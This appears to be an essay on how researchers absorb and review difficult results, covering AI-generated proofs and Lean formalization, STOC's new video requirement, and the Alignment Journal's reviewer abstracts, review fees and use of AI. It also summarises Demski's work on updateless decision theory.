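The Liquid Tensor Experiment took a year and a half. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude translated Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Nobody is going to read all of the code, which runs to about 100,000 lines for each printed page, presumably because it also has to supply much of the mathematics that Wiles could take for granted.

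AI also began to produce new theorems faster than people could take them in. On 6 October OpenAI released what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, described as 372 huge results. He wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of the results, which came with a Lean certificate, is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems even slightly better approximate answers are too hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. When she asked an AI model for the main guarantees of one component, it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper.

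Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of which include some Lean code. If a small team needs a month to absorb each paper, 60 teams would need about a year to absorb them all.

People have already started explaining such results, one at a time. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes OpenAI's new result on colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known since 2018 that this takes at least five colours, because a network of 1,581 points can't be coloured this way with four. The new proof rules out five in two steps. It shows that if five colours were enough, there would also be a colouring of a better-behaved kind, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch had assumed that OpenAI ruled out five by searching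 for a bigger network. A reader of his explanation can state the plan of the proof and knows which step to ask about.

### Cheap networks

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) shows the same work being done before publication. It solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose links between four towns cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). Taking the links from cheapest to most expensive, and skipping any that would close a loop, selects those costing 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7.

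That method has to sort the links first, which takes longer than reading them. Every method has to read the links, so the ideal running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that an algorithm that makes random choices had already achieved this ideal. The best algorithm without random choices missed it only by a factor that grows like the inverse of the Ackermann function, which is at most about 4 for any network that could exist.

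The new algorithm may therefore save no time in practice. Its value lies in showing why the last tiny factor was unnecessary, and it has none until people understand that. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that a version of OpenAI's Astra model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the argument carefully before simplifying and clarifying it, in effect writing an explainer for the AI's original research.

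*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes from one point, cited the new algorithm within a week. It used AI for some of its own proofs and came with Lean files for its main results. The citation shows that the new algorithm's paper had readers in a neighbouring subject, though not that they had mastered the proof.

### A video with every paper

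Not everyone who uses AI to generate papers will do this work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of this risk. Its committee's statement, *Explaining the New Policies*, says that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them, and that they would then give talks at which they couldn't answer basic questions. The committee also feared that it would have too many papers to discuss properly.

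STOC submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may appear on at most five. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI. Each paper also needs a video in which at least one author explains it. The committee says the video is mainly meant to make sure the authors understand the result and can present it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to be visible and do the talking.

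STOC's *Call for Papers* requires the first twelve pages of a submission to explain the work's importance and key ideas to theoretical computer scientists in general, not just specialists. The committee may reject a paper without a full review if reviewers would have to reconstruct its central ideas from an unclear presentation, a standard that Thurston's papers on foliations might not have met.

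Despite the limit, submissions rose from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 on STOC's public list. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours. If one person watched each video, that would be about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, though reviewers don't have to watch them.

The committee calls all this an experiment. The complaint was that authors couldn't answer questions, and a video is obviously a weak test of that because nobody can question a recording. An author could learn a 25-minute script, perhaps one that an AI wrote, and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow thought that viewers could probably spot such a script. He worried more that reviewers would mark down people who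 aren't native speakers of English. His worry has some basis, because the instructions describe the video as supplementary but also allow reviewers to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". A ten-minute call with one question about a small case would test understanding better, though it would be harder to organise for 1,665 papers.

### What agent foundations can copy

Agent foundations is small enough for such calls. Everyone at the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon could question a speaker directly, and a researcher who posts a new theory can expect to know many of its serious readers by name. Thurston's second strategy also suits the field. Garrabrant left the infinite case of finite factored sets open, and Mayer took it up. If Garrabrant had waited until the theory was complete, others would have had less reason to learn it.

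The danger Thurston described in foliations, of driving people out of the field, is less relevant to agent foundations because it has fewer people to lose. Kosoy estimated in early 2023 that three people fully understood the infra-Bayesianism sequence. Thurston's notes went to 1,200 people, many of whom already had doctorates in neighbouring subjects and could run a seminar on a difficult chapter without him. People writing explainers in agent foundations can't count on such readers, so they have to teach more of the background, and fewer people will use what they teach.

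Set theorists put up with a mysterious method because it settled a famous question, the continuum hypothesis, and they had more questions of the same type to answer. Agent foundations also lacks a result like this. Dewey and Matolcsi asked for something similar when they wanted these theories to fix a fault in a real system or solve a problem from outside the theory. One such result would probably persuade more people to struggle through the definitions than another introduction would.

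The abc dispute shows that a theory's author and a few close colleagues saying it works is weak evidence that it does. Infra-Bayesianism and condensation have roughly this level of support. Mochizuki and Scholze at least agree that their dispute is about whether one inequality follows from what comes before it. The doubts about MIRI's work in 2016 were mostly about whether it was useful for AI safety, and mathematicians have no standard of proof for that.

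AI provers will therefore help agent foundations with proving theorems, which is the smaller of its problems. A model might soon prove the general agreement theorem for the string version of condensation. The usefulness of that result would still depend on whether condensation is a good definition of a concept, and the field is too small to assign three experts to simplify every proof a model produces.

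The easiest practice to borrow is keeping a folder of examples, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment did. Researchers could write Eisenstat's definition and the three-word world in Lean, and have Lean confirm the excess for each arrangement. They could then add the three coin-toss bits that have no perfect condensation. Anyone who later received a long machine-written theorem about condensation could use those cases to see what the theorem is about before deciding whether to read the proof.

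## Can a journal do what forum explainers cannot?

None of the infra-Bayesian proof posts on LessWrong has a comment, so readers can't tell whether anybody has checked the proofs. In 2026 a group of researchers founded a journal partly to deal with this problem.

Jess Riedel, Dan MacKinlay and three colleagues set out their plans for the Alignment Journal in April. They thought every existing venue had a serious fault. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Forums are extremely fast, and a few papers get close scrutiny there, but the founders wrote that other work often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular.

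The AI Alignment Forum's creators expected a forum to review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. It is certainly faster, and its readers do find mistakes. One found the flaw in condensation's definition of equivalent sets of variables. But that reader was commenting on Demski's popularization, which presumably had more readers than Eisenstat's forty pages of mathematics.

Iliad, which is helping to launch the journal, had already tried peer review at its conferences. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 progress report, the first collection contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. The organisers had asked each author to review two other random submissions, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next conference, ODYSSEY, held in Berkeley in August 2025, the organisers offered to pay reviewers and asked them for a new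 kind of abstract.

The founders chose a journal over another conference so that authors could submit at any time and editors could look for reviewers in neighbouring fields. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) made a similar change in October. It had been assigning all its reviewers at once, as a conference does, and found that this tended to match papers with whoever was available.

### What the journal accepts

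A paper submitted to the Alignment Journal should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The paper could present a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors list agent foundations among the subjects they especially welcome. They also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalize something, if the authors can say why the attempts failed.

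They judge papers on correctness, insight and value. Correctness includes stating serious caveats prominently. Insight means improving our principled understanding of intelligent systems. For value, a paper has to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This standard suits a small field because a paper on condensation could meet it with only a handful of readers.

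The journal could also publish an explainer, since its editors don't require strict novelty and will accept insightful work that translates or synthesizes existing ideas. When a reader asked in 2025 about a paper classifying definitions of "agent", the organisers of the ODYSSEY proceedings said they would love to see one. But the journal's editors reject surveys without deep synthesis before sending them to reviewers. They also reject reports of what someone found inside a model at that stage, unless the author makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

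Under these rules, Wache's explainer might be accepted, because it derives its main example a second time in Pearl's framework. The April explainer of condensation would be a harder case because of its experiments on GPT-2. Most short introductions to infra-Bayesianism would probably be rejected.

Authors must also post their work on a standard preprint server first, and the published version is permanent. In 2025 the organisers considered "living" papers that authors could keep updating, as forum writers can. Demski and Garrabrant revised *Embedded Agency* two years after it appeared, and the notation of infra-Bayesianism has changed since 2020. A forum is probably the better place for an explainer of a theory that is still changing.

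### Who decides, and what has come out

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy and specialists in machine learning, philosophy and theoretical neuroscience. The seven advisers include Aaronson, Hutter and Christiano.

An editor who knows agent foundations this well helps, but the journal still needs reviewers. Kosoy estimates that three people fully understood the infra-Bayesianism sequence. If Kosoy and Appel are two of them, only one is left to review their work, and the journal's first papers each need two or three reviewers. Mochizuki's case also shows that acceptance by a journal close to the author may settle little. In April the founders had not yet chosen a policy on conflicts of interest. By September they had arranged for complaints against editors to go to any adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman.

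The editors started by inviting selected authors. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. The journal's home page listed four papers under review that day and none published, and the journal still seems to have published no papers by early December. One of the four examines the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so at least one work of synthesis has reached review. For now, the only evidence about how the journal's methods work comes from ODYSSEY.

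### The reviewer abstract

Peer review takes a lot of expert time, but readers usually learn only that a journal accepted the paper. Publishing the whole discussion would tell them more, but the founders think people are less honest in public, and a long argument is hard to read. Their compromise is the reviewer abstract, a public summary that appears beside the author's own abstract. (The home page now calls it a "review summary".)

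At the end of the review, the editor asks one reviewer to write the summary. The reviewer may reuse anything from the discussion, including text by the authors and other reviewers. At ODYSSEY the suggested length was 150 to 500 words. The summary should cover the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and implications, how it relates to earlier work, and who is likely to find it worth reading. The reviewer is instructed to describe a weakness exactly instead of just calling something weak, so that readers can judge for themselves.

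The authors then see the text and can ask for changes, though they don't have to agree with all of it. If they object and can't persuade the reviewer, the editor looks for wording both sides can accept, perhaps with help from other editors. If that fails, the authors can withdraw the paper, and the journal publishes nothing. The founders had worried about conflict at this stage, but there was very little at ODYSSEY. Reviewers can sign the abstract or stay anonymous.

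The founders also considered having editors write these summaries. An editor might be more neutral, but the journal doesn't pay its editors, and they don't study a paper as closely as its reviewers do.

### When does an agent trust itself?

The founders published three reviewer abstracts from ODYSSEY as examples. One is for Demski's *Communication & Trust*, a paper about updateless decision theory.

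Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for $100. After heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. People who would pay gain $4,950 on average. An agent that decides only after seeing tails will keep its $100, because it can no longer win the $10,000. The predictor foresees this and gives it nothing after heads, so the agent gains nothing on average. Before the toss, this agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the plan that was best before the toss, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

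A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it. Demski tries to prove this for updateless decision theory, but the result can't hold in every situation. For example, a predictor might fine every agent that uses the theory, whatever the agent does, and the agent would then want a different theory. Demski therefore defines *fair* problems, which judge an agent only by its decisions. In these problems, an agent can also send messages between its earlier and later stages, so it can often advise its later self instead of rewriting it.

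Demski proves that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. He also gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling and therefore justified.

Little of this is in Demski's own abstract, which is about 100 words long. He names the people whose ideas he builds on and says that communication can act as a "release valve" for pressures that might lead an agent to modify itself. He doesn't mention fairness. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, wrote about five times as much and thought the definition of fairness was perhaps the more important contribution.

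Herrmann also warns that the formalism, which uses finite factored sets, is dense, and that readers looking for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic because the paper's purpose is to clarify concepts. Herrmann adds that the framework makes a substantial assumption, since an agent's different instances have to recognise one another and coordinate. It also treats two copies that see different colours in the same way as one agent that could see either colour. That fits updateless theories better than their rivals, so the paper is less useful for deciding between them.

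Herrmann's most useful warning is that the new proofs also rely on strong assumptions, which readers should examine carefully. Readers could easily suppose otherwise from Demski's abstract, where he says that earlier proofs were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions.

In *research reflections*, Demski agrees that the paper "leaves much to be desired". Writing it also made Garrabrant's work on factored sets "urgently interesting" to him, when before it had been theoretically interesting. He is another example of someone who applied that theory to his own problem when he had a use for it. But the paper grew out of a discussion with Garrabrant, so few other readers could have come to the theory the same way.

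Herrmann's summary can help someone decide whether to spend a week on the paper, but it can't replace studying it. He mentions a "Third Button problem" without giving its rules, and he doesn't work through a case. On the four grades of use, someone who had read the summary could state the main results but not compute anything with them.

The reviewers are just as frank in the other two published examples. An anonymous reviewer called a result on random neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. Rif Saurous pointed out that nothing learns in the mathematical model one paper uses to describe how AI abilities grow with a model's size. The founders picked these examples to show the value of the format, so a typical reviewer abstract may be less informative.

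### Paying for review

At ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, this came to about $850 a paper. By April 2026, seven months after the conference, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The first reports arrived promptly and later replies slowly, but the conference's deadlines may explain this just as well as the payments do.

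The Alignment Journal plans to pay more. Under one possible scheme, the basic fee for a paper of $p$ pages, without appendices, would be

$$\$100 + \$20p .$$

An excellent review would earn double the basic fee. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

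The founders list several risks:

- Reviewers may dispute an editor's judgement of their work, or suspect that positive reviews earn more.
- Other academics may find the payments strange or untrustworthy.
- Editors may favour people they know.
- Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. They could ask the journal to give it to charity, but the founders admit that this is a weaker incentive.

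Paying by the page could also make editors prefer short papers, which the founders think may be a good thing. They are prepared to change or drop the payments if they work badly.

Page counts are a poor guide to difficulty in agent foundations. A reviewer would earn about $900 for an ordinary review of Eisenstat's paper, or $22.50 an hour if it took 40 hours. Fees on this scale would not compensate an outsider for spending 400 hours learning a theory, as the makers of the infra-Bayesianism videos did. So the payments may persuade people who already know a theory to read a proof carefully, but they probably won't create new experts.

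The fees also reward reviewing more than explaining. A reviewer could earn $1,500 for excellent work on 20 pages, while Matolcsi's prize-winning explanation of infra-Bayesianism earned $1,110. The journal has announced no payments for authors, so someone who published an explainer there would not be paid.

### What Distill's history suggests

From 2017 to 2021, Distill put its effort into teaching, publishing explanatory articles on machine learning, many with interactive diagrams. ODYSSEY's organisers expected about 25 submissions. Editing each for 50 hours, as Distill's volunteers did for some early articles, would take 1,250 hours, or about eight months of one person's full-time work.

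The Alignment Journal's founders say they have taken the lesson seriously. They want articles that read well in a web browser, but they don't plan to support interactive diagrams, which they think take too much work for a modest benefit. They were willing to start with plain PDFs. The organisers of the ODYSSEY proceedings had offered authors a little mentoring, but only while there were few papers.

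This should help the editors avoid burnout, but it also removes most of what made Distill good at explaining things. The journal also handles credit more conventionally, giving articles permanent identifiers and treating them as the official version of the work. That may satisfy some of the institutions that Distill never convinced.

The three kinds of publication compare roughly like this:

| | Forum post | Explainer | Journal article |
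|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Anyone interested, often nobody | The writer, while learning the theory | Two or three selected reviewers |
| Speed | Comments within hours or days | Often months or years after the theory | Unknown, but Iliad's first proceedings took over eight months |
| Teaching | Depends on the author | The main purpose | Caveats and advice on who should read it |
| Credit | Votes and reputation | Votes, occasionally a prize | A citable publication, and signed summaries for reviewers |

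The journal could teach more with little extra work by asking for one small worked case in every paper that introduces a definition. When a reviewer asked MIRI for an example in 2016, Soares needed only a few sentences to provide one. The published criteria don't require this, but a reviewer who can't work out a simple case could ask the author for one.

### Help from AI

Authors and reviewers may use AI freely, but the Alignment Journal plans to hold them responsible for what they write and to require reviewers to disclose AI use. The editors' own first priority is using AI to find reviewers. Many existing tools learn from citations which papers are related, so they miss people who study the same thing under another name. A language model might detect the connection.

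Kosoy and Appel discovered late how much infra-Bayesianism overlapped with imprecise probability and economics. An expert in either field could have told them so without first mastering the whole sequence. Forum explainers eventually made some of these connections, but a journal editor could look for such an expert before publication.

The founders also want AI to look for mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. If this proves reliable, the system could return a paper to its authors before an editor reads it, and they could resubmit it after considering the criticism. Reviewers may get a separate AI report, but only after they have written their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

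A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 submissions in full review one AI-written report, for less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reports above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty and importance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI report had changed their evaluation. Newer models are much stronger and may judge importance better, but if they don't, they will help agent foundations more with its proofs than with its definitions.

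In another trial, at the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI model privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 human reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The founders would like to try this, with an editor checking the suggestions first.

A commenter on *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* was more worried about AI-written submissions. The commenter wanted a filter from the start, because poor papers are getting easier to produce and harder to detect, and a successful journal will attract more of them. The founders replied that editors could reject them by hand for now, but that they didn't know how soon they would need automated tools. Another commenter asked who was funding the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is covering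 the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

STOC's submissions doubled in a year, so the worry about volume is reasonable. But the journal's more immediate problem may be finding reviewers. On the day it opened to everyone, its four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.
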